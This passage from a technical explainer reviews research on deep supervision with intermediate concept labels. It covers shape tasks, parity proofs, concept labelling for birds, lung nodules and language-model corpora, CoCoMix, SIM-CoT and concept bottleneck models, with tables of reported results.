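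Placement also matters in language tasks. Søgaard and Goldberg (2016), in *Deep multi-task learning with low level tasks supervised at lower layers*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, on chunking (grouping words into short phrases) and supertagging (giving each word a detailed grammatical category). Adding a loss for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, consistently worked better at the innermost layer than at the outermost. They argue that the harder tasks can then build on the simpler representation. Parts of speech are not strictly a necessary condition here, because a noun phrase can contain an article and an adjective as well as a noun, so the order can evidently help even where the formal argument does not apply.

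### Two easy tasks that are hard together

So far the difficulty has been choosing among networks that all fit the training data. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) studied a task on which many networks did no better than guessing. Each black-and-white image contains three small shapes made of squares. There are ten kinds of shape, and the network must answer whether all three in the image are the same kind. Each shape occupies one cell of an 8 × 8 grid and may be rotated or doubled in size.

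The task combines recognising shapes with comparing them, and Gülçehre and Bengio found each half easy on its own. A network learned to recognise the shapes perfectly in one pass through 40,000 images. Given the kinds of shape directly, a network with one hidden layer learned to compare them without error after very few passes. Learning both from the yes-or-no answer is much harder, because a single shape carries no information about that answer. Knowing that the top left cell contains an F-shaped piece doesn't make "all the same" more or less likely. A unit that starts to detect that piece is of little use until other units detect the other pieces and later layers compare them, so the gradient does little to strengthen it.

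Gülçehre and Bengio supplied the missing step by training the lower part of a network to identify the shape in each cell or label the cell as empty. They then trained the upper part to answer the question from those predictions. For comparison, they trained a network with the same structure on the final answer alone.

| Training images | Test error without shape labels | Test error with shape labels |
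|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| 40,000 | 36.0% | 3.1% |
| 80,000 | 12.4% | 0.01% |

Decision trees, support vector machines and a standard convolutional network all had error rates close to the 50% expected from guessing. The network without shape labels made no errors on its training images at any of the three sizes, so it had also learned a solution that did not generalise. Overfitting doesn't fully explain this, because a similar network still had a test error of 27.5% after seeing more than a million freshly generated images, which it could not have memorised. Gülçehre and Bengio concluded that the shape labels made training easier and also steered it towards solutions that generalise.

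This experiment trained the two parts separately, so it is not deep supervision as defined here. A further experiment came closer by training the whole network on a weighted sum, λ · L_shapes + (1 − λ) · L_answer. The weight λ started at 1, so only the shape loss counted, and fell steadily to 0.1 over the first 10,000 updates. The network fitted its training data faster than one trained without shape labels, which overfitted.

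Gülçehre and Bengio also tried using the shape labels for a single pass through 40,000 images, after which the test error was 39%. They then trained on the yes-or-no answer alone, and the error reached zero within 18 more passes. The labels helped by giving training a better starting point. But after the first pass, no part of the loss kept the intermediate units tied to shapes, so a concept can help a network learn without necessarily remaining readable in the finished network.

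### Solving the task without the labels

Two years later, Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the same task without shape labels. They used a small fully connected network with 98.5% fewer weights than the original and trained it with techniques that had since become common, including batch normalisation and Adam, which adapts the size of each weight's updates. The network reached 100% accuracy with 486,000 training images. With 80,000 images its error was 1%, still higher than the 0.01% that Gülçehre and Bengio had achieved with labels. Ramapuram and Webb also rebuilt the original network and found that it did make progress after more than 1,000 passes through the data.

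A task that is hard for one training method can evidently be easy for another, so a failure to learn without intermediate labels doesn't prove that the labels are necessary. The reply does less to weaken the claim that the labels make learning more efficient, since they gave lower error from the same number of images. But that comparison doesn't count the 64 shape labels that came with each labelled image, one for every cell. Someone would have had to pay for those labels if a program had not generated the images.

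Ramapuram and Webb then proposed a harder task, All-Pairs, in which a network must decide whether the symbols in an image can be divided into matching pairs. In the version with eight symbols of up to four kinds, a 34-layer residual network averaged 78.8% accuracy, and no run of any conventional network they tried exceeded 92% after 100 million training images. The separate steps were again easy to learn. A simple network learned to tell all eighteen symbols apart, and another solved the eight-symbol task when given a count of each kind of symbol.

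A network called TypeNet compares each part of the image with a set of learned templates and adds up the results over the whole image, without using the counts as training targets. It reached 100% on the eight-symbol task and the next two levels of difficulty, but not on the level after that, which had fourteen symbols. So a designer who knows the intermediate step can sometimes build it into the network's structure instead of providing labels for it. However, this doesn't name the features, and a learned template may not correspond to a symbol that a person would recognise.

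### What theory says about intermediate answers

Experiments like these can't rule out that a better training method would make the intermediate labels unnecessary, but for some problems a mathematical proof can. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that certain functions are practically impossible to learn from final answers alone but become learnable when intermediate answers are also given.

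The main example is parity. An input has 32 bits, and the task is to say whether the number of 1s among 16 particular bits is odd or even. The learner isn't told which 16 bits matter. Flipping any one of them changes the answer, so knowing only 15 of them doesn't help predict it. The learner therefore can't find the relevant bits one at a time, and there are about 601 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32.

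The intermediate labels give the parity of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four, then of eight, and finally of all 16. There are 15 labels, counting the final answer, and each depends on only two earlier values. To find which two bits determine one of the first labels, a learner needs to consider only 496 pairs.

Wies and colleagues analysed a recurrent network that reads the input, then writes the intermediate answers one at a time, reading each back before writing the next. During training, it reads the correct earlier answers instead of its own. They proved that when the network later relies on its own answers, its final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates at the separate steps. For example, if there are 15 steps and each is wrong 0.1% of the time when given correct earlier answers, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

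The number of training steps needed grows only polynomially with input length when the intermediate labels are provided, but without them the error stays close to 50% unless the number of steps grows exponentially. This negative result applies to full gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step. Wies and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random samples of the data, can learn parities efficiently from specially constructed starting weights.

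They extend the positive result to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a function can be broken down into a circuit of simple logical operations, and it becomes learnable when the result of every operation is labelled. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from inputs and final answers alone. For those functions, improvements in training of the kind Ramapuram and Webb relied on would not be enough.

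Wies and colleagues tested whether the parity result also holds for Transformers the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model. Without intermediate labels, a Transformer had learned nothing about the 32-bit task after more than two million training steps, but with these labels, it learned the task easily. Accuracy tended to stay at the level of guessing and then rise quickly to above 95%, which fits a problem where knowing only some of the relevant bits does not help predict the answer.

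The proof does not transfer directly to a side head on a hidden layer, because a side head's prediction isn't passed on to the later layers. In the network that Wies and colleagues analysed, the intermediate answers are part of the text the network reads, so later steps can use them.

The theorem also assumes far more supervision than most designers could provide. It requires a correct label for every step, and in the parity example the number of labels grows in proportion to the input's length. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate labels could bring a similar advantage, and they say it is unclear which tasks need to be broken down at all. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a bird classifier would benefit in this way from training on a few dozen labelled features, because those features cover only some of the steps between the pixels and the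 species.

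## Choosing the concepts and obtaining labels for them

For the bird classifier, someone has to decide that "red wing" is worth learning, then label thousands of photographs by whether the wing is red. An auxiliary loss trains a layer to reproduce those labels, including the mistakes, so the choice of concepts and the accuracy of the labels limit what concept supervision can achieve.

### What makes a concept a usable target

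People have to agree on when the concept is present, as they probably would for "red wing" but not for "elegant wing". Raw agreement can be misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark a hooked beak in 10% of photographs. If they chose those photographs at random, they would still agree on 82% of all the photographs, so an observed agreement of 90% is only 8 percentage points better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement.

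The concept also has to be relevant to the task and vary between examples. Shen, Han and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network for Lung Nodule Malignancy*, trained a network to predict from CT scans whether a nodule, a small lump in the lung, is malignant, with side heads for features that radiologists use. They left out the nodule's internal structure because radiologists had marked nearly every nodule as soft tissue, so the label carried almost no information. They also left out spiculation (a spiky edge) and lobulation (a lobed edge), which radiologists consider important for judging malignancy, because the archive that hosts the scans had reported inconsistent annotations for some cases.

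The side head has to sit deep enough for the layers below it to compute the concept. Otherwise, it may label a red bird feeder as a red wing. One rough check is to train probes at several depths of a network trained without the concept loss and see where they can first predict the concept. This check can suggest a deeper layer than necessary, because training with the concept loss may teach an earlier layer to compute the concept.

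### Labels from people

The CUB dataset, the usual source of concept labels for birds, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowd workers answered questions about each bird's features, such as the shape of its beak and the colour of its wings. The answers give 312 yes-or-no attributes per photograph, or about 3.7 million labels. The workers were not bird experts, and their answers for photographs of the same species often conflict. A common remedy is to give every photograph of a species the majority answer for each attribute across that species.

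The vote removes much of the random error but introduces systematic error. If most photographs of a species show a red-winged male, the brown female is also labelled "red wing", as is a bird whose wings are hidden behind a branch. The vote also makes each concept an exact function of the species, which satisfies the strict definition of an intermediate concept given earlier. But a side head can then reach zero loss by recognising the species and outputting its usual features. The brown female's wings don't show the labelled colour, so the side head has to infer that label from her species.

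Radiologists know more than crowd workers but cost far more. Shen and colleagues used a collection of 1,018 cases in which four radiologists annotated the scans and rated each nodule of at least 3 mm on five- or six-point scales. They kept nodules that at least three radiologists had identified. For most features, they averaged the ratings and applied a cut-off of 4, so that a high average meant "sharp margin" and a low one meant "poorly defined margin". Taken literally, this rule labels the margin of a nodule rated 3, 4, 4 and 4 as poorly defined, because the average is 3.75, even though three of the four radiologists rated it on the sharp side. The rule also gives borderline and extreme nodules the same label if they fall on the same side of the cut-off.

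This left 4,252 annotations, in which a nodule marked by four radiologists counts four times. About 88% were labeled as solid in texture, and about 88% as having no calcification. A side head that always gave those two answers would be right about 88% of the time on each concept without learning anything about the image, so the loss had to correct for the imbalance.

A more serious difficulty is that the collection does not include the patients' diagnoses. The final label was the radiologists' rating of how likely a nodule was to be malignant, so the same people assigned both the concept labels and the final label from the same scan. If radiologists tend to rate nodules with ragged margins as malignant, the network will learn to do the same, whether or not ragged margins predict cancer. Shen and colleagues report significantly better results than common 3D networks, but the improvement was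 in matching radiologists' opinions.

### Labels from image-text and language models

Label-free concept bottlenecks use two other models instead of paid human annotators. A language model first lists features that would help someone recognise each class, such as "a hooked beak" for a falcon. An image-text model such as CLIP, trained on captioned pictures to give matching images and phrases similar vectors, then scores how well each phrase fits each photograph. These scores become the training targets. A designer can add or remove concepts without hiring people to label the photographs.

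The language model draws on what people write about falcons, so it may propose features that no photograph shows, such as great speed in a dive. The image-text model measures how strongly an image is associated with a phrase. Captions that mention hooked beaks mostly accompany pictures of birds of prey, so a falcon with its head turned away may still get a high score for "hooked beak". The species-wide vote produces the same error, but here it is harder to notice because it doesn't come from a deliberate choice.

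For text, one language model can both propose the concepts and label the text with them. Researchers have done this for small collections of reviews and news stories. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such labels are high quality but find the concept lists far too narrow for a model trained on web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. They also rejected a published dictionary of 40,000 frequent words, since single words can't express ideas that take several sentences. Their company, Guide Labs, built its own system, Atlas.

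### Tagging more than a trillion tokens

Atlas divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, ending each passage once it reached about 150 tokens, or 256 in mathematics and code. Mistral-Small-3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each passage, covering its subject, purpose and tone. For example, the tags for a passage about characters fishing in a Pokémon cartoon included "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "lure-use". Madsen and colleagues chose this model mainly because it kept to the required format; an error rate of 1% would have spoiled nearly half a million passages.

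There were about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Atlas turned each distinct tag into a vector and grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that tags like "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up in the same cluster. The language model scored how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and about 17,000 clusters failed. The model then named and described the remaining clusters and merged near-duplicates over several rounds, which left about 33,600 concepts. Short fixed lists for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment brought the total to 33,732.

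Running a 24-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have been expensive, so Guide Labs trained a much smaller one, built on an encoder with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict the concepts directly from a passage. The smaller model learned from 2.3 million tagged passages and then labelled about 11 billion passages containing 1.5 trillion tokens. The company used these labels to train its language model Steerling-8B.

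The labels became less accurate at each step. Mistral-Small-3.1 also judged the labels, rating from 1 to 5 how clearly a tag or concept was present in its passage. The average rating was 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the concepts made from them and 2.94 for the small model's predictions on new passages. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 or more as a success, but the judge's instructions define 2 as a tangential connection or a surface-level mention. Their reported success rates, mostly above 95%, are therefore weak evidence that a concept is central to a passage.

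The judge is also the model that wrote the tags and named the concepts, which could make its ratings lenient. Madsen and colleagues compared its ratings with people's on 50 passages, and the people's were about 0.4 points higher, so the judge does not seem to have been lenient. That comparison covers only the tags and the concepts made from them. The figures they give for the small model's predictions, which supply the training labels, come only from the judge. Ratings of assigned concepts also can't show which concepts the system missed.

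### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a fluent name to a cluster of unrelated tags, and people may accept it because it sounds reasonable. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran a study in which people had to find the concept themselves before seeing any name for it.

For each concept c, they collected the passages that Atlas had labelled with it and ranked the words in them by lift:

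lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word that makes up 0.2% of the words in those passages and 0.01% of all words has a lift of 20. The researchers removed very common words such as "the", which have a lift near 1, and very rare words. This left a list of words characteristic of the concept.

Nine people saw only these lists, which covered 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest branches of a library classification and ten from the rest. For each list, they wrote a name and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. The 303 ratings averaged 3.52. Of these, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2, meaning that the person saw mostly noise. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43 (the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between concepts). The annotators agreed unanimously on whether the words were coherent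 for only 53% of the concepts.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well several candidate names fitted a word list, without knowing where the names came from. None of them rated a name they had written. The candidates usually included the Atlas name, two names that people had written in the first phase, and two distractors from similar concepts.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Number of ratings |
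|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 | 402 |
| Concept with a similar vector | 2.72 | 205 |
| Neighbouring concept in the library classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

Raters favored the Atlas name over the human one with a probability of 0.62 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.66). Its lead was 0.22 points for the least coherent word lists and about half a point for the others. Madsen and colleagues argue that the lead would not depend on the quality of the evidence if the model were inventing plausible names.

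The study gives good evidence that Atlas names are no worse than the names people give to the same words. The comparison slightly favoured the language model, which had named each cluster from 50 to 100 of its tags, while the human annotators had only the word list and sometimes lacked knowledge of the subject. The second phase covered just 34 concepts, about one in a thousand. Madsen and colleagues say that the result supports their naming method but does not validate each concept, and that the raters judged names against word lists, not the original passages. A well-named concept could therefore still be attached to the wrong passages. The first phase is less encouraging, because in nearly half of the responses participants did not find a clearly recognisable concept in the words.

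### Missing and coarse labels

The tagging model listed only the concepts it detected in a passage, so a missing tag may mean either that the concept is absent or that the model failed to detect it.

Cross-entropy trains a side head to match the frequency of the label, so missed tags lower its predictions. Suppose the tagger labels a random 60% of the ironic passages as ironic and never applies the label to other passages. If training treats missing tags as "no", a perfect side head would predict 0.6 for every ironic passage and 0 for the rest, and a cut-off of 0.5 would classify every passage correctly. If the tagger labels only 40% of the ironic passages, the side head would predict 0.4 for each of them, and the same cut-off would classify them all as not ironic. A lower cut-off would fix the problem, because the ironic passages would still score higher than the rest, but the designer would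 need some carefully checked examples to choose it.

Training only on the positive labels is not enough either, because a side head that always predicted "yes" would have no loss. The small model in Atlas combines a loss on the positive labels with one that penalises overconfident predictions on unlabelled concepts, without treating them all as absent. Steerling-8B learns from this model's predictions with an ordinary cross-entropy loss, which treats any concept the small model did not assign as absent.

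Taggers rarely omit labels at random. A tagger is more likely to miss dry understatement than obvious sarcasm, and a side head trained on its labels will learn to detect sarcasm. Extra data doesn't correct this error, because the new labels have the same gap.

Labels can also be too coarse. Atlas labels whole passages, while a language model has separate activations for every token, and a passage labeled "fishing" may have only four words about fishing. A designer can apply the label to every token, which is wrong for most of them, or require only that at least one token show the concept, as Guide Labs does. The second option is closer to what the label means, but the loss is then the same whether the model responds to the word "lure" or to the full stop after it.

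### Features taken from another network

A designer can also take targets from the hidden layers of an existing model instead of from people or a tagger. This is usually done with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) used a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to help train new models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, a method they call CoCoMix.

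For each token, CoCoMix estimates how strongly each GPT-2 feature affects the prediction of the next token, by multiplying the feature's value by the gradient of the prediction loss. The K features with the highest scores become the targets. A linear side head on the new model gives every feature i a probability pᵢ, and the concept loss is

L_concept = −(1/K) · Σ log pᵢ

where the sum runs over the K selected features. This is added to the next-token loss with a weight λ. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the concept loss can't fall to zero unless K is 1. It is lowest, at log K, when the side head gives each selected feature a probability of 1/K.

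CoCoMix also passes the predictions to the later layers. It compresses the side head's highest-scoring features into one vector and inserts that vector into the sequence after the token's own activations.

The comparison below used 20 billion training tokens. Distillation, the standard way to learn from an existing model, imitates that model's next-token probabilities. Each cell gives average perplexity on three text collections, then average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

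| Model size | Next-token loss only | With distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 61.8; 42.7% | 58.5; 42.8% | 58.2; 42.9% |
| 386 million | 24.2; 46.8% | 23.4; 47.0% | 21.4; 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | 18.6; 48.7% | 18.5; 49.1% | 18.1; 49.7% |

In a longer run with 200 billion tokens, the largest CoCoMix model matched ordinary training after 21.5% fewer tokens. Computation did not fall by the same proportion, because the inserted vectors double the sequence length in the later layers. Tack and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more computation than ordinary training.

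In tests on the smallest model, the concept loss alone, which is the part that counts as deep supervision, reduced perplexity only modestly. Inserting the vectors without the concept loss did little, and the two together worked best. Predicting GPT-2's raw activations instead of its sparse features made the model worse, so the division into features evidently matters for learning.

Sparse-autoencoder features may not be concepts. Each feature has an exact rule for when it is present, but it has no name until someone examines the texts that activate it and suggests one. Tack and colleagues show that increasing a feature related to website addresses makes their model write website addresses. They present this one clear case through sample completions and do not systematically test how many features have meanings that people would recognise.

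Other research gives mixed evidence. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey work that uses language models to describe the internal components of other models. In a common test, another model predicts a component's activations from the description alone. In an early study of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Those descriptions were for single units, which often respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these, but Feldhus and Kopf also cite results in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes.

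A feature can help answer a question about a concept without representing the concept itself. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a system that compresses a language model's activations into a few learned features, which a second model uses to answer questions about the language model. In one example, the question was whether the language model assumed its user was female, and the descriptions of the relevant features mentioned gender and female pronouns. In another, the language model assumed a male user, and the features shown were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Those names may well help predict the answer, but a person writing a rule for "male" would not choose them.

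CoCoMix is therefore better evidence that intermediate targets help a language model learn than that they make it interpretable. Tack and colleagues suggest that future versions could leave out unsafe features during training. That would require finding out what each feature means, which brings back much of the labelling work that the method avoids.

### Written reasoning as a target for hidden reasoning

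Many language models do better at arithmetic problems when they write out the steps before the answer. To save time, some methods replace the written steps with hidden ones, so people have no steps to read. The model feeds its last-layer activations back in as if they were the next token, and repeats this a fixed number of times before it writes the answer.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that these hidden steps can also stop working. The accuracy of Coconut, a method that trains the hidden steps using only the final answer, generally rose as the number of steps increased from one to four, then fell to 12.5% at five. In the failed models, the vectors for different steps had become nearly identical. They still represented numbers but had lost almost all information about operators such as plus and minus.

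SIM-CoT gives each hidden step its own target. The training problems come with written solutions, broken into steps such as 12 × 3 = 36. A side head receives the vector zₖ for step k and has to write that step one token at a time. The loss for the step is

Lₖ = −Σ log p(yₜ | zₖ, earlier tokens of the step)

where yₜ is the correct token at position t. The total loss is a weighted sum of these step losses and the loss on the final answer. After training, the side head can be thrown away, or kept to show what each vector encodes.

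With GPT-2 on school mathematics problems, SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%. A model that wrote out its steps got 42.7% and used more than twice as many tokens. On three other sets of problems, Coconut's average rose from 42.6% to 46.9%. CODI, which already trains the hidden steps to imitate a written solution as a whole, gained much less, going from 42.0% to 42.6%. With the larger LLaMA models, adding SIM-CoT to CODI raised accuracy by 3.4 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.5 at 3 billion and 3.0 at 8 billion. Wei and colleagues also report that training remained stable with 8 or 16 hidden steps, where earlier methods such as Coconut collapsed.

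The method needs no human annotators, since GPT-4 generated most of the 385,000 training examples, but it does need solutions that divide neatly into steps. Arithmetic solutions are easy to divide because each step is an equation, but a legal argument or a proof by contradiction has no obvious division, so it is unclear which sentence a designer should assign to which vector.

The side head is very strong because it has the same architecture as the language model, so its success does not show that the hidden step has a simple form. During training, it also receives the correct earlier tokens of each step, so after "12 × 3 =" it can compute 36 without the hidden vector. A low loss shows that the vector contains enough information for the side head to reconstruct the step, but that information may be only the numbers and the operator. When people use the side head to read a hidden step, the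 side head may have done some of the arithmetic they see.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI methods which build in human knowledge tend to help at first, then lose to general methods that make better use of growing computation. Applied to hidden layers, his argument implies that a network with enough data will find better intermediate features than any a designer would list. For example, birdwatchers describe birds by parts such as wings and beaks, but these may not be the best features for telling 200 species apart. If they aren't, a loss that trains the network to represent them would take up capacity and pull the gradient away from better features.

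Some of the evidence already described supports this. The theory behind intermediate concepts predicts that they help most when data are scarce, and Ramapuram and Webb solved a task without the intermediate labels that had once seemed necessary. Other results count against it. Wies and colleagues proved that some functions cannot be learned efficiently from final answers alone, CoCoMix's lead over ordinary training grew as training went on, and SIM-CoT still helped at 8 billion parameters. But neither CoCoMix nor SIM-CoT uses hand-chosen concepts, and both experiments are small by the standards of 2026, so they can't show what such concepts would do in the largest models.

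Designers can also respond by leaving room for features that nobody named. An ordinary side head does this automatically because it leaves most of the layer free. The objection is much stronger when every prediction has to pass through the named concepts, because the network then can't use a distinction missing from the list. Following earlier work on image generators, Madsen and colleagues add a residual channel, an unlabelled path that carries whatever the named concepts do not cover. In their experiments, a concept layer with such a channel reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with the amount of computation.

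A residual channel large enough to carry everything the concepts leave out can also carry what they contain, and the network may come to rely on it for nearly all of its predictions. The concept values would remain accurate, but changing "red wing" would have little effect on the predicted species. The designer therefore has to limit how much the network uses the channel, for example by switching it off at random during training, and each such limit brings back some of the restriction the channel was meant to remove.

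## Concept bottlenecks, which force predictions through the labelled concepts

With an ordinary side head, the later layers may not use the concept that the head predicts. A concept bottleneck passes only the concept values to the later layers, so the final prediction has to be computed from them.

Researchers used this design to recognise faces and animals in 2009, but networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon overtook it in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, returned to it with a simple way of converting an existing network. The designer resizes one hidden layer so that it has exactly one unit per concept, then adds a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. If g stands for the layers up to the bottleneck and f for the layers after it, the network computes

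ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

where x is the photograph, ĉ the list of predicted concept values and ŷ the predicted species.

Koh and colleagues contrast this with networks whose last layers take both the concepts and the photograph as input. Editing a concept in these networks affects the prediction, but the last layers can still detect wing colour from the photograph, so nobody can change that one concept in isolation.

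### Three ways to train the two parts

Let c be the true concept values for x and y its true label, and let L_C be the concept loss and L_Y the label loss. The sums are over the training examples.

Independent: choose g to minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c), and choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y).

Sequential: choose g in the same way, then choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).

Joint: choose f and g together to minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c)].

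Independent training preserves the meaning of the concept values. The label loss never reaches g, and f learns only from true values, so a 1 for "red wing" means the same thing in f's input as in the annotations. The drawback is that f must later use g's imperfect predictions, which it wasn't trained on.

Sequential training also keeps the label loss from changing g, but it lets f adapt to g's mistakes. If g outputs 0.6 for most red wings, f learns to treat 0.6 as red. Gülçehre and Bengio trained their shape network this way.

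In joint training, the gradient of the loss on the final label passes through f into g, where it can move the concept values away from their labels if that helps to predict the species. Increasing λ, the weight on the concept loss, limits this. At λ = 0 the network is an ordinary one with a narrow layer, and as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested all three schemes on two tasks. The first was to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3 for knee X-rays, using 36,369 observations from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The ten concepts were features that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second task was to name the species in the CUB photographs, with 112 of the attributes as concepts, labelled by the species-wide vote described earlier. For the knees,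 f was a small three-layer network, and for the birds it was a single linear layer.

The knee columns below give root-mean-square errors, in grades for severity and in standard deviations for the concepts. The bird columns give the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | Knee severity | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
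| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network (concepts read by a probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary network with a concept side head | 0.425 | not given | 16.2% | not given |

On the knee-grading task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The sequential model, trained on about a quarter of the data, matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so the list covers most of what determines it.

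On the birds, the bottleneck raised the error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. A concept error of 3.4% means almost four wrong concepts per photograph, and f has no other information to correct them with. Missing concepts can't explain the increase, because after the species-wide vote the 112 concepts identify the species perfectly. The last row suggests that the bottleneck's true effect is even larger. The network with a side head learned from the same concept labels without having to predict through them, and the error was 3.7 to 8.1 points higher with the bottleneck than with that network.

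Koh and colleagues also analysed when a bottleneck should help, in a simple case where the concepts are noisy linear functions of the input and the target is a noisy linear function of the concepts. With k concepts, d input numbers, and noise variances σ_C² for the concepts and σ_Y² for the target, they compared the excess errors of an independent bottleneck and an ordinary model. As the training set grows, the ratio of the first to the second is at most

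((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, and noise variances of σ_Y² = 1 for the target and σ_C² = 0.1 for the concepts, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the ordinary model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the limit rises to about half. The analysis assumes that the concepts contain everything relevant to the target, which is often untrue.

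The comparison with probes favours training on concepts from the start. The raw error rates for the birds can be misleading, though, because a concept is present in only about one photograph in ten. A probe that always answered "no" would be wrong about 10% of the time, hardly worse than the actual probe's 9.3%. The F1 score, which ignores correct "no" answers, was 0.77 for the probe and 0.92 for the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues probed the ordinary bird network at only one layer near the output, so probing an earlier layer might have worked better. On the knees they probed many layers, and the best probe still did clearly worse than the bottleneck.

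### Correcting a concept by hand

If an expert sees that a concept value is wrong, she can replace it and run f again. Suppose that evening light has made a brown wing look red, and the network predicts 0.9 for "red wing" and 0.8 for "crest". A linear last layer computes the scores for two species:

cardinal = 4 · (red wing) + 2 · (crest) − 3

waxwing = −2 · (red wing) + 2 · (crest) + 1

| Value of "red wing" | Cardinal score | Waxwing score | Probability of cardinal |
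|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as predicted | 2.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 0, as corrected | −1.4 | 2.6 | 2% |

Each score changes by the concept's weight times the change in its value, so the cardinal's score falls by 3.6 and the waxwing's rises by 1.8. Correcting "crest" from 0.8 to 1 would add 0.4 to both scores and leave the probabilities unchanged. A correction helps only if the concept distinguishes between the species that are still plausible.

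Koh and colleagues simulated such an expert by replacing predicted concept values with the labels in the dataset. On the knee data, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With no corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the other two. It did best once all ten concepts had their true values, as one would expect, since only its f had learned from true values.

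The effect of correcting concepts also depended on the weight λ. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, giving the concepts little weight, replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased the error. The predicted values had become so different from the labels that f could no longer use correct ones. More surprisingly, corrections helped less when f was a linear layer than when it had three layers, even though accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain this.

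For the birds, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts as a group, because one answer about wing colour settles several concepts at once. In the sequential and joint models, f takes the log-odds of each concept, log(p/(1 − p)), as input, and these would be infinite for a probability of exactly 1. They therefore set the log-odds to the 95th percentile of the values seen in training if the concept was present, and to the 5th if it was absent.

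Species error fell substantially in the independent and sequential models, but only after several groups were corrected. This was partly because the order was random and many corrections were irrelevant. Corrections did not help the joint model. A version of it that passed probabilities to f responded to corrections, but its error without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the original joint model.

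These bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and its answers come from the species-wide vote, which may still give a brown female a 1 for "red wing". A real birdwatcher would enter 0 for that bird, which might make the prediction worse. The knee results are better evidence that corrections help because the labels describe individual X-rays, but no radiologist worked with the model.

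### When the concept list is incomplete

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built a task in *Concept Embedding Models* to measure how much accuracy a bottleneck loses when its concept list is incomplete. Eight yes-or-no attributes of celebrities' faces define 256 classes, but the networks get concept labels for only six of the attributes. Knowing those six narrows the answer to four classes. If the other two attributes were evenly split and unrelated to the first six, even a bottleneck with perfect concept values would be right only a quarter of the time.

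| Model | Birds, all 112 concepts | Faces, 6 of 8 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73.4% | 26.8% |
| Bottleneck with values rounded to 0 or 1 | 67.1% | 24.2% |
| Bottleneck with probabilities | 73.0% | 25.1% |
| Bottleneck with a residual channel | 70.7% | 30.2% |
| Bottleneck with a vector for each concept | 77.1% | 30.6% |

The figures are accuracies averaged over five runs. For every comparable model, the bird accuracies are lower than those Koh and colleagues reported, probably because the networks and training differ, so only comparisons within the table are informative.

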